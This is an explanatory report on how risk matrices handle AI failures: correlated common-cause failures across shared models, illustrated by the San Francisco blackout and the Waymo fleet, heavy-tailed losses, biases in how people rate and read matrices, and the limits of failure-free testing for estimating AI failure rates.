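Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI triage tool, which helps staff decide which emergency patients to see first. Each tool has a 1% chance per year of failing badly, at a cost of €2 million. Every hospital's matrix gives this risk a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3, for a score of 12. Across all the hospitals, there is an average of one such failure a year.

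If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year comes from the binomial distribution:

P(10 or more) = sum over k from 10 to 100 of C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k hospitals out of 100. The answer is about 8 in 100 million.

Now suppose all 100 hospitals use the same model, and any fault in it affects them all at once. In 99 years out of 100 no tool fails, and in the remaining year every hospital's tool fails. The chance of ten or more failures is now 1%, more than 100,000 times higher than if the tools failed independently. Each hospital's matrix is unchanged, and so is the expected loss if each failure still costs €2 million. Each failure would probably cost more, because a hospital whose tool fails alone can send patients to a neighbour, but that doesn't help when the neighbours' tools have failed too.

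Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several systems fail together because they share a fault, a supplier or a triggering condition. Most real cases lie somewhere between full independence and a single shared fate. The simplest way to describe them is the beta factor (β), the fraction of each system's failures that come from a shared cause. If each system fails with probability p, the model has two parts:

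- a shared event with probability β × p, which hits every system
- separate failures with probability (1 − β) × p for each system

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the shared event has a probability of 0.1% a year. It accounts for almost all the chance of ten or more failures, since separate failures add only about 3 in 100 million.

| | Independent | β = 10% | Fully shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score in each hospital's matrix | 12 | 12 | 12 |
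| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | 0.000008% | 0.1% | 1% |

Even a β of 1% would make ten or more failures about 1,300 times as likely as they would be if the hospitals failed independently. Assuming β is zero is therefore a much worse mistake than getting it wrong by a factor of ten. A record without failures gives little reassurance either, because hospitals that share one model completely have a 90% chance of going ten years without a single failure.

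The beta factor also limits how much a backup reduces risk. If two tools each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, both would fail in about one year in 10,000 if they were independent, but in about one year in 900 with a β of 10%. According to Krisper, the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets engineers split a demanding safety requirement between simpler subsystems only if those subsystems are independent. Engineers have to establish independence separately, because the standard's risk ratings don't show it.

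The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects everything. A real fault might affect only the hospitals with a certain brand of scanner. Fault trees and Bayesian networks can represent such partial links.

### How often do AI models fail together?

For ordinary hardware, engineers can estimate β from failure records. For AI, the nearest substitute is experiments that test whether models make the same mistakes. When failures are rare, β roughly equals the correlation between two systems' failures, so these experiments give some idea of its size. But they mostly measure everyday errors, and the correlation could be higher or lower for rare, serious faults.

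Organisations have a good reason to choose the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the argument to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. In the hospital example, each hospital would sensibly buy the tool with the fewest errors, but none would factor in the risk that they all fail together.

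Copies of one model are close to being a single system. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents built on the same language model answered 50 forecasting questions, and their errors had a correlation of 0.68. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

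which comes to only about 1.4 for ten agents. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, give or take 5.2 points, and one agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The nine extra agents added no detectable accuracy.

Buying from different companies may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Programming is a fairer test, since each task has a correct answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were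 independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. The same paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If that also holds for serious faults, β could rise even as each tool fails less often.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored pairs of models by how differently they seem to produce their answers. On ten benchmarks, failures were 48% less correlated in the most diverse fifth of pairs than in the least diverse fifth. Using a dissimilar model as a backup therefore probably lowers β, but the most diverse pairs still failed together more often than they would by chance.

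Systems can also fail together because they share a supplier, regardless of any errors in their models. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. AI was not involved, and the victims had little in common except the supplier. A driverless fleet depends on one company in a similar way. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web (2026) contrasted this with a human driver falling ill at the wheel, which creates only one hazard.

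### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 120,000 customers and leaving many traffic lights dark. PG&E hired the consulting firm Exponent to find the cause. Rodríguez (2026) reported in *New report shows what caused San Francisco's blackout in December* that Exponent concluded an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge, had started the fire, most likely because moisture and surface contamination made a piece of equipment fail. PG&E had noticed damage to an insulating board at the substation in November and had taken some corrective action.

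Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes also request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

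Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. In total, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. Waymo adds that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and only 829 cars were in the area. SFCTA also reported at least 63 manual retrievals.

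*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move another Waymo so that more crews could get in. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. The agency acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the harm the cars did from the harm the power cut would have done anyway.

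A risk matrix for a single car would have given little warning. The hazard "car waits too long at a dark signal" usually causes a delay of a few minutes, which is far below the lowest severity category on the five-by-five matrix. That rating is fair for one car on an ordinary day. But the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem, and they all ran the same software and sent requests to the same pool of remote staff.

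Such a pool can fail quickly once requests exceed its capacity. In a hypothetical example, ten employees who each answer one request a minute can handle 600 an hour. At 500 requests an hour, cars wait only briefly. At 700, the backlog grows by 100 an hour, so after two hours 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes 20 minutes. Waymo's practice of confirming had worked in smaller power cuts, as one would expect of a system still below capacity, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform in a larger one.

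The power cut also made each blocked street more dangerous, because emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day and the fire department received 58% more. A matrix has separate axes for likelihood and severity, but the power cut raised both.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that a company may struggle to clear such a jam if it manages each vehicle independently rather than as part of a larger system. He adds that if the power cut had knocked out all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help. He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants, so the failure was foreseeable to people who were looking at the fleet as a whole.

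Waymo has since added alerts for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. Its product director told city supervisors that it can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to ask for help at dead signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Shared software lets one fault stop every car, but it also lets Waymo fix every car at once. Outsiders still can't judge how large a surge in requests the company could now handle, because it declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has.

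A storm forecast was another shared trigger in November 2026. Waymo paused all its San Francisco service ahead of the storms, after its cars had caused traffic backups during flooding the week before, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Pausing keeps the cars from blocking streets, but it also removes the whole fleet at once. That is a minor inconvenience while people have other ways to travel, but it would be more serious in a city that depended on driverless cars.

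### Losses without a typical size

A severity category works best when a hazard has a typical loss. Some hazards, such as blackouts, don't have one, because most failures cause small losses and a few cause enormous ones. Tail risk is the part of total risk that comes from those rare, enormous losses.

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of such losses. Suppose an AI failure always costs at least €1 million, and the probability that it costs more than x million is

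P(loss > x) = (1 ÷ x)^1.5

An exponent below 1.5 would make huge losses more common. The table compares the distribution with exponent 1.5 to an exponential distribution with the same minimum and mean, in which the probability of a loss falls much faster as the loss gets larger.

| | Pareto, exponent 1.5 | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median loss | €1.6 million | €2.4 million |
| Mean loss | €3 million | €3 million |
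| 1-in-100 loss | €22 million | €10 million |
| 1-in-1,000 loss | €100 million | €15 million |
| Average of the worst 1 in 1,000 | €300 million | €17 million |

In the five-by-five matrix, an assessor would choose severity 3 based on the median or mean Pareto loss, but severity 5 based on the 1-in-1,000 loss. Neither rating describes the hazard, because about 97% of failures fall within severity 3 but the other 3% account for nearly a third of the expected loss.

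The assessor could split the hazard into several rows. If the failure has a probability of 0.02 a year, losses of €1–10 million score 12, losses of €10–100 million score 8, and anything larger scores 5. The matrix then contains one moderate hazard and two that look minor, with no rule for combining them. Experience may not reveal the larger losses either, because after 20 such failures there is a 53% chance that none has cost more than €10 million.

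The last row of the table gives the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. It reflects how bad the worst cases get, while the 1-in-1,000 loss shows only where they begin. It also distinguishes between the hospital cases that have the same matrix rating and expected loss. In the worst 1% of years, an average of 4.4 hospitals fail if they are independent, about 14 if β is 10%, and all 100 if they share everything.

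The weakness of expected shortfall is that it depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. If the exponent were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the average of the worst 1 in 1,000 losses would rise from €300 million to about €1.9 billion. An exponent estimated from 20 past failures would have a standard error of about 0.3, too large to reliably distinguish between those two values, and an operator of new AI systems would probably have fewer than 20 failures to work from. Expected shortfall is therefore more useful for showing how much depends on the tail than for producing a single defensible figure.

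### Spending from the top of a list

Linked risks also affect how an organisation should spend its safety budget. Suppose a utility has €50,000. Its largest hazard has an expected loss of €200,000 a year, and a €50,000 remedy would halve that loss, saving €100,000. Four other hazards, all from the same supplier's model, have expected losses of €80,000 each. A €50,000 independent fallback would halve all four losses, saving €160,000. A manager who works down a ranked list of hazards would spend the whole budget on the largest one and have nothing left for the fallback, which would save more.

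Ranking remedies instead of hazards would solve this problem, but Cox (2009) argued in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that it also fails when the remedies' benefits are uncertain and correlated. Suppose the utility can afford two of three remedies, and each would save the same amount if it worked. Remedies A and B rely on the same fault detector, which has an 80% chance of working, so they succeed or fail together. Remedy C relies on something else and has a 70% chance of working.

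A ranked list puts A and B at the top, but choosing both leaves a 20% chance that neither works. Choosing A and C cuts that chance to 6% (0.2 × 0.3) and lowers the average number of working remedies only from 1.6 to 1.5. A utility that badly wants at least one remedy to work should choose A and C, but scoring each remedy separately could not reveal this. Cox recommends portfolio optimisation, which compares whole sets of remedies, much as an investor chooses a mix of shares rather than just those with the highest expected returns.

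The objection applies to every ranked list, even one sorted by perfectly accurate expected losses, so replacing colour ratings with euro amounts would not resolve it. Full optimisation needs estimates of how the benefits are correlated, and for AI those would be rough at best. Without estimating probabilities, a team can still check which hazards share a supplier or a remedy.

### The reasonable worst case

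National governments partly address both linked failures and extreme losses. The UK's National Risk Register rates each risk by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. The register still uses a five-by-five matrix, but the scenario can describe many failures at once.

In the hospital example, a health ministry could list "the shared triage model fails in every hospital" as a separate hazard. With full sharing, the probability is 0.01 and the loss is at least €200 million, so the hazard scores 20, compared with 12 in each hospital's matrix. With a β of 10%, the score is 15. A matrix can therefore include a common-cause failure if someone responsible for the whole group lists it. The ministry would first need to know which hospitals use which model, and a single hospital is unlikely to have that information.

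Deciding what counts as "reasonable" is harder. For the Pareto losses above, officials who stop at the 1-in-100 case would plan for €22 million (severity 4), while those who stop at the 1-in-1,000 case would plan for €100 million (severity 5). Any cutoff leaves out larger losses. Officials can also choose the wrong scenario. The UK's 2017 register had a separate entry for pandemic flu, and its scenario for other new infectious diseases involved up to 100 deaths, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

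A register also usually describes one event per entry. San Francisco could have had a sensible worst case for a power cut and another for a robotaxi breakdown without considering an ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi on a night with unusually many emergency calls. SFMTA has asked California's regulators to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and rehearse those plans with the city when asked.

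## How well do people fill in and read risk matrices, and can better design fix them?

Assessors fill in a risk matrix by choosing a likelihood and a severity category for each hazard. Managers, who are often different people, then read the matrix and decide what to do. Better labels have measurably helped readers, but getting assessors to agree has proved harder.

### What assessors mean by "likely"

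Many matrices label their likelihood categories only with words. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret such words in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which publishes a table giving each word a numerical range. The IPCC defines "very likely" as at least 90%, but readers' estimates ran from 43% to 99%, according to Wolters Kluwer. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that showing people the IPCC's table only slightly improved their agreement with it. The ranges people gave for different words also overlapped heavily.

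Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. The lowest estimate was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that the IPCC's "likely" starts at 66% and NATO's at 60%. The forecasters' estimates may be low because a 10% chance of an avalanche already seems high to someone deciding whether to cross a slope. An engineer might call a 2% chance of a blackout "likely" for a similar reason.

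Words for small probabilities cause the same problem. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review drawing on 24 studies, found that people interpret "rare" as a 10% risk on average. Many matrices use "rare" for their lowest likelihood category, but 10% a year falls in the highest category of the five-by-five matrix above.

Severity ratings also vary. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, nurses rated identical scenarios. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 chose "moderate harm" and 103 chose "sentinel event", two categories higher. They agreed more about surgery on the wrong part of the body, which 203 called a sentinel event. That may be because wrong-site surgery is already an injury, while a mislabelled specimen could lead to anything from a repeated test to treatment of the wrong patient. A false alert from a hospital's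 AI tool is more like the mislabelled specimen, since the harm depends on what staff do next.

Small disagreements between assessors have large effects on the score. If one assessor rates a hazard 3 for both likelihood and severity and another rates it 4 for both, the scores are 9 and 16, and the typical expected losses differ by a factor of 100.

Discussion and practice may not make assessors' ratings agree. Ball and Watt studied hazards in public leisure and travel, and found that assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, which still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. They traced the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, which a clearer definition of "likely" wouldn't change.

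### Crowding in the middle

Assessors also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, a habit called centring bias. Siefert and Smith (2010), in *Cognitive Biases in the Risk Matrix*, counted the ratings that two industrial programmes had first given to 1,412 risks:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 58 | 272 | 754 | 288 | 40 |
| Severity | 20 | 145 | 538 | 599 | 110 |

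More than half the risks have a likelihood of 3, and only 7% have a 1 or a 5. About 81% have a severity of 3 or 4. The two ratings are only weakly correlated (0.22). If they were independent, about 43% of all the risks would fall in two of the 25 cells, and range compression would be considerably worse in practice than one would expect from the grid alone.

Siefert and Smith attribute the likelihoods to people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and the high severities to factors that make a harm feel worse, such as dread or lack of control. The response scale may also affect the ratings. In their illustration, someone answering a survey about weekly television hours ticks the third of six boxes, whether it stands for 9–12 hours or 5–6.

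The counts can't show how much of the crowding is bias, because nobody knew the true probabilities and losses. Some of it may reflect which risks were recorded, since engineers seldom list trivial ones and a programme facing near-certain disaster would probably not have survived to be in the data. Wolters Kluwer attributes to Thomas and colleagues the finding that 75% of likelihood ratings were 2, 3 or 4. This is weaker evidence of centring than it sounds, because those three categories would hold 60% of the ratings if people used all five equally. The same categories hold 93% of the ratings in Siefert and Smith's data.

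### Getting the rating one wants

A high rating often means expensive work or approval from a senior manager, so a team may prefer a lower one. In *Risk matrices*, Pickering and Cowley (2010) warn of "reverse engineering", in which assessors start from the score they want and adjust the likelihood or severity until they get it.

They can do this without lying about any figure. The grid operator's forecasting failure scored 12, based on a probability of 0.02 a year and a €9 million loss to society. Suppose the operator itself would bear €900,000 of that loss.

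| Choice | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original assessment | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Count only the operator's own losses | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| State the probability per evening instead of per year | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last row works because 0.02 a year is about 0.00005 per evening. The customers face the same risk of a power cut in all three rows. A reviewer can object only if the matrix specifies the time period and whose losses count.

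Krisper finds similar leeway in the car safety standard ISO 26262, whose risk rating depends partly on how often drivers meet a dangerous situation. One category covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where six times a year belongs. Engineers may also measure exposure by share of operating time rather than frequency, and switching between the two can change the category. Krisper estimates that lowering a component from the strictest safety level to the next one halves the development effort, which gives engineers a strong incentive to choose the lower rating.

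Whoever draws the colour boundaries has even more influence. Pickering and Cowley use a grid whose axes both run from 0 to 1, with risk as the product of the two. If "high" risk starts at 0.67 and "low" risk ends at 0.33, high risks take up about 6% of the area and low risks 70%. Moving the boundaries to 0.4 and 0.1 changes those shares to 23% and 33%.

### Two experiments on readers

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested whether members of the UK public understand a matrix that someone else has filled in. The hazards were hypothetical floods called "risk A" and "risk B". The matrix followed the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood category covers probabilities five times as high as those in the category below.

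Readers of such a matrix have to remember that the steps between its rows are unequal. Suppose one measure cuts a flood's probability from 20% to 4% and another cuts a different flood's from 0.8% to 0.16%. Both floods move down one row, but the first measure lowers the probability by 16 percentage points and the second by only 0.64.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short text with the same information. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks.

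| Format | Average score out of 18 |
| --- | --- |
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Square cells | 7.20 |
| Logarithmic matrix | 7.75 |
| Text | 7.21 |

Participants did not score significantly higher with the standard matrix than with the text. They did with the logarithmic matrix, but only by about half a question. Participants struggled to judge how much larger one risk was than another, but they had little trouble with simpler tasks such as reading off a risk's likelihood, where users of the standard matrix averaged 6.80 out of 8.

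The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the numbers on the axes. Half saw the usual labels 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.61 with the usual labels and 10.39 with the new ones. Sutherland and colleagues had told both groups that each level was five times the previous one, so the new labels helped by reminding people of this. People could almost read off the new labels how many times more likely one risk was than another, but the improvement remained large when the researchers excluded the questions that asked this.

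These averages combine people who saw a matrix with people who saw text. For the standard matrix with a separate key, the new labels raised the score from 7.60 to 10.32. Text with the same labels and key scored 10.91, so the labels seem to have mattered more than the grid. Matrices had a small advantage over text when the researchers added the simpler questions, with the standard matrix scoring 13.99 out of 24 and text scoring 12.90.

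Even with the best combination of labels and layout, participants averaged only 11.05 out of 18. Experienced managers might do better than the public, since Sutherland and colleagues found that people who had used a risk matrix before did relatively well with the standard one. Each participant also saw only one or two risks at a time, and a matrix may have a bigger advantage over text when there are thirty.

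Colour can also distort how people choose between ways of reducing risk. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. They recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform. To see what this bias could cost, suppose a team colours the five-by-five matrix by the sum of the ranks, with green up to 5 and red from 7. Lowering a typical hazard's sum from 6 to 5 turns it green and saves about €9,000 a year. Lowering one from 9 to 8 saves about €9 million a year, but the hazard stays red.

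### Redrawing the grid

The simplest fix is to define each category with numbers, a time period and a stated kind of loss. This makes ratings harder to manipulate and disagreements between assessors more specific. *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organisations still prefer words because they worry that numbers suggest false precision. Sutherland and colleagues accept that their new labels could do the same but consider vague words the greater danger. They cite intelligence analysts who used "serious possibility" for odds ranging from 20% to 80%.

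Cox's colouring rules guarantee that two hazards are ranked correctly only when one is red and the other is green. A five-by-five grid that follows these rules, with evenly divided axes, has 3 red cells and 17 green ones. If hazards are spread evenly across the grid, only about 16% of random pairs contain one red and one green hazard (2 × 3/25 × 17/25). Pickering and Cowley give half that figure because they count only one of the two possible orders.

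Duijm, a safety researcher, recommended in 2015 replacing the cells with a continuous probability–consequence diagram. Assessors plot each hazard as a point on two logarithmic axes. Hazards with the same expected loss then lie on a straight diagonal line, and the organisation can draw its limit of acceptable risk along one of these lines. The pump-control and load-balancing faults, which both scored 12 on the five-by-five matrix, would appear near opposite corners of the cell they used to share.

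A single point may make an estimate look more certain than it is. If the engineers think the forecasting failure has a probability between 0.005 and 0.08 a year, they can instead draw a bar covering expected losses from €45,000 to €720,000. Duijm acknowledged that it is hard to work out how long such bars should be. The diagram removes range compression and sudden jumps at cell edges, but it still depends on the assessors' estimates.

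### Checking ratings against outcomes

None of these changes shows whether an assessor's likelihoods are any good. Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, address that problem for weather warnings in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. Several weather services use a matrix to choose warning levels but seldom check the results rigorously. According to Taggart and Wilke, the UK Met Office evaluates its matrix warnings subjectively, and a recent attempt at a more objective check ran into difficulties.

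Their first change is to nest the severity categories. In one example, a matrix for heavy rain warnings in Sydney has columns for more than 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm in a day, so a day with 220 mm counts in all three. The forecaster picks a likelihood for every column, and the highest warning level among the chosen cells becomes the official warning.

Nested categories prevent a lower-risk forecast from triggering a warning when a higher-risk one does not, which can happen with separate categories. Suppose a service issues a warning when any category has a probability of at least 10%. One forecast gives 9% each to moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives 11% to moderate rain and 0% to the other two. With separate categories, only the second forecast triggers a warning, although the first implies a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. With nested categories, the first column shows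 the probability of at least moderate rain, so the first forecast triggers a warning too.

The second change is a penalty score. Every boundary between two likelihood categories is a probability threshold, *p*. If the forecaster goes above the threshold and the event doesn't happen, the penalty is *p*. If the forecaster stays below and the event does happen, the penalty is 1 − *p*. At a threshold of 20%, a missed event therefore costs four times as much as a false alarm. For a forecaster who believes the probability is *q*, the average penalties are:

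going above the threshold: (1 − q) × p

staying below it: q × (1 − p)

The first is smaller exactly when *q* is greater than *p*, so forecasters get the best average score by choosing the category they actually believe. The total score is a weighted sum of these penalties over all columns and thresholds.

Taggart and Wilke tested the score on invented forecasters, using a million days of simulated temperatures. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who never warned averaged 0.418, one who knew only the seasonal pattern averaged 0.188, and one who also knew the broader weather pattern averaged 0.066. Two others had the same information as the best forecaster but deliberately warned too often or too rarely, and each scored about 5% worse. The score can therefore be used to detect the kind of manipulation described above, although a 5% difference would be hard to see in a short record.

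Weather services can check their forecasts every day, but an operator that expects an AI failure once in 50 years may wait decades for one. The operator could score its engineers' probability estimates for milder, more frequent events, such as tomorrow's demand forecast being wrong by more than 5%, 10% or 20%. A year of daily results would show whether the engineers judge ordinary errors well, which is some, but not strong, evidence of how well they judge a rare cold spell.

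| Repair | What it fixes | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical definitions | Some disagreement over words, some manipulation | Differing beliefs about the hazard, centring |
| Labels 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 | Some errors in comparing ranks | Range compression |
| Consistent colouring | Red risks that are smaller than green ones | Many pairs without a clear order |
| Continuous diagram | Range compression, jumps at cell edges | Poor estimates |
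| Nested categories with a score | Severe outcomes split between columns, unchecked ratings | Too few outcomes for rare failures |

A team could adopt all five and still miss that two of its hazards depend on the same supplier.

### The practitioners' defence

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) defends the matrix as a rough sorting tool, since it seldom matters whether a risk is third or fourth on a list. He also values it for keeping workshops on track and presenting a lot of information at a glance. The UK Ministry of Defence finds it useful for showing senior managers the main risks without overwhelming them with detail. Talbot thinks most of the flaws appear only when an organisation uses the matrix by itself.

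Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar ratings if they have clear category definitions and a precise statement of each risk, covering its source, the event, the asset affected and the consequence. "AI failure" would be too vague to rate, but "an unfamiliar cold spell makes the model forecast too little demand, so the grid runs short of reserve power and customers lose supply" would meet his standard. He offers no data showing that ratings would then agree. Ball and Watt's results give some reason to doubt it, though they concern leisure hazards, which people may well disagree about more than a power grid.

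In his own example of a workshop, assessors consider the risk that a colleague slips on water from a leaking kitchen pipe, and at first call it unlikely. After finding more than seven such accidents in ten years of incident reports, they raise the likelihood. The risk rating only moves from "very low" to "low". The more useful result is that the assessors checked the records, which they might not have done if they hadn't had to choose a category.

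There is little evidence that risk matrices lead to better decisions. Experiments by Sutherland and colleagues measured comprehension and found that matrices had at most a modest advantage over text. Pickering and Cowley found little scientific analysis of whether matrices improve outcomes, and Talbot's case for matrices rests on professional experience. A direct test would give comparable teams the same hazards and budget, with and without a matrix, and compare how much risk each team removed.

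Pickering and Cowley would rather have organisations spend less time rating risks and more time controlling them. They cite guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that goes straight from identifying a hazard to deciding what to do about it, and Swedish guidance from the 1980s that reserved detailed assessment for hazards without an obvious remedy. Talbot makes a similar point about the leaking pipe, which is probably cheap enough to repair whatever its rating. Some AI hazards also have obvious remedies. If the booking service's AI agent didn't need to change any records, the owner could give it read-only access to the database without first agreeing on how likely a careless update was.

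## Why is it hard to give an AI failure a likelihood and a severity?

The likelihood of an AI failure depends on whether it is measured per decision or per year. Suppose a water utility's AI system makes 20,000 valve decisions a day, and one in a million is seriously wrong. The likelihood of a serious error is 0.000001 per decision, which is below the lowest row of the five-by-five matrix. But the system makes 7.3 million decisions a year, so the utility should expect about 7.3 serious errors a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9%.

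The matrix's likelihoods are per year, so the utility should use the second figure. An assessor can easily get this wrong, because developers usually report errors per prediction. The EU AI Act doesn't settle which figure to use either. Its definition of risk leaves open which event the probability describes, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They compare it to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. If that means rain falls on 40% of similar days, today may well stay dry, but if it means rain will fall for 40% of the day, some rain is almost certain.

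To convert an error rate per decision into a yearly likelihood, an assessor also needs to know whether errors come singly or in bursts. Suppose the utility's errors all come from one sensor fault that occurs once in ten years and causes 73 errors in a day. The developer's figure is still one in a million and the average is still 7.3 errors a year, but the chance of any error in a given year is now just under 10%. The hazard moves down from row 5 to row 4, and its severity is now that of 73 errors on the same day.

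### What failure-free tests can show

Engineers who have never seen a system fail can still put an upper limit on how often it fails. If the probability of failure is p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher than the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. For the valve system, the rule gives:

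| Failure-free decisions | Upper bound per decision | Errors a year that the bound allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 2,190 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 22 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 7.3 |
| 2.2 billion | 1.4 in a billion | 0.01 |

If the system makes 20,000 decisions a day, a test of 10,000 decisions without a mistake can't rule out six serious errors a day. To show that the system belongs in row 3 or lower, with a likelihood below 0.01 a year, the utility would need the test in the last line of the table, which would take 300 years. Developers need so many miles to show that driverless cars are safe for the same reason. Three hundred utilities with the same system could pool one year of experience. A simulator could run the decisions much faster, but it contains only the situations that someone thought to include.

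People also disagree about what a record without failures means. Suppose an AI system that closes a gas valve in an emergency passes 2,000 simulated emergencies, and real emergencies happen about once a year.

| Reading of the 2,000 clean tests | Probability of failure per year | Row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed frequency | 0 | below row 1 |
| Bayesian estimate, 1 ÷ (n + 2) | 0.0005 | 2 |
| 95% upper bound, 3 ÷ n | 0.0015 | 3 |

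A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which is a view of how plausible each failure probability is before any testing, and updates it with the test results. The formula here uses a prior in which every probability is equally plausible, and a different prior would give a different estimate. Gasiola and colleagues describe all three readings and warn that the first, the observed frequency, gives companies a reason to test less. Twenty tests without a failure also give an observed frequency of zero, although the upper bound on the failure probability is about 14%. A company that has to report the upper bound can lower it only by testing more.

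### Changed conditions and changed models

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use. This assumption can fail because of distribution shift, a change between the conditions an AI model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Suppose the demand-forecasting model described earlier has made 43,800 hourly forecasts over five years with mild winters, without a serious failure. None of those hours fell in an unusual cold spell, so for cold spells n is zero and the upper bound is 100%. Even for mild weather, 43,800 overstates the evidence, because forecasts for neighbouring hours share the same weather and are not independent trials.

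To give that failure a likelihood of 0.02 a year, the engineers would have had to multiply two estimates, for example one cold spell in ten years and one failure in every five cold spells. They can take the first from weather records, at least if the climate is stable. The second is close to a guess. If they find anything from one failure in 50 cold spells to one in two plausible, the likelihood ranges from 0.002 to 0.05 a year, which covers parts of two rows of the matrix.

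A model update causes a similar problem. Strictly, a new version is a new system, and its n starts again at zero. Results from the old version are still some evidence if the change was small, but engineers have no accepted rule for how much weight to give them. A failure-free period of T years gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ T failures a year, so if the supplier updates the model every three months, the bound for any one version, from its own record, can't fall below 12 failures a year, even if that version never fails. The operator can rerun its saved tests on each version, which catches old faults that have returned but is less likely to catch new ones.

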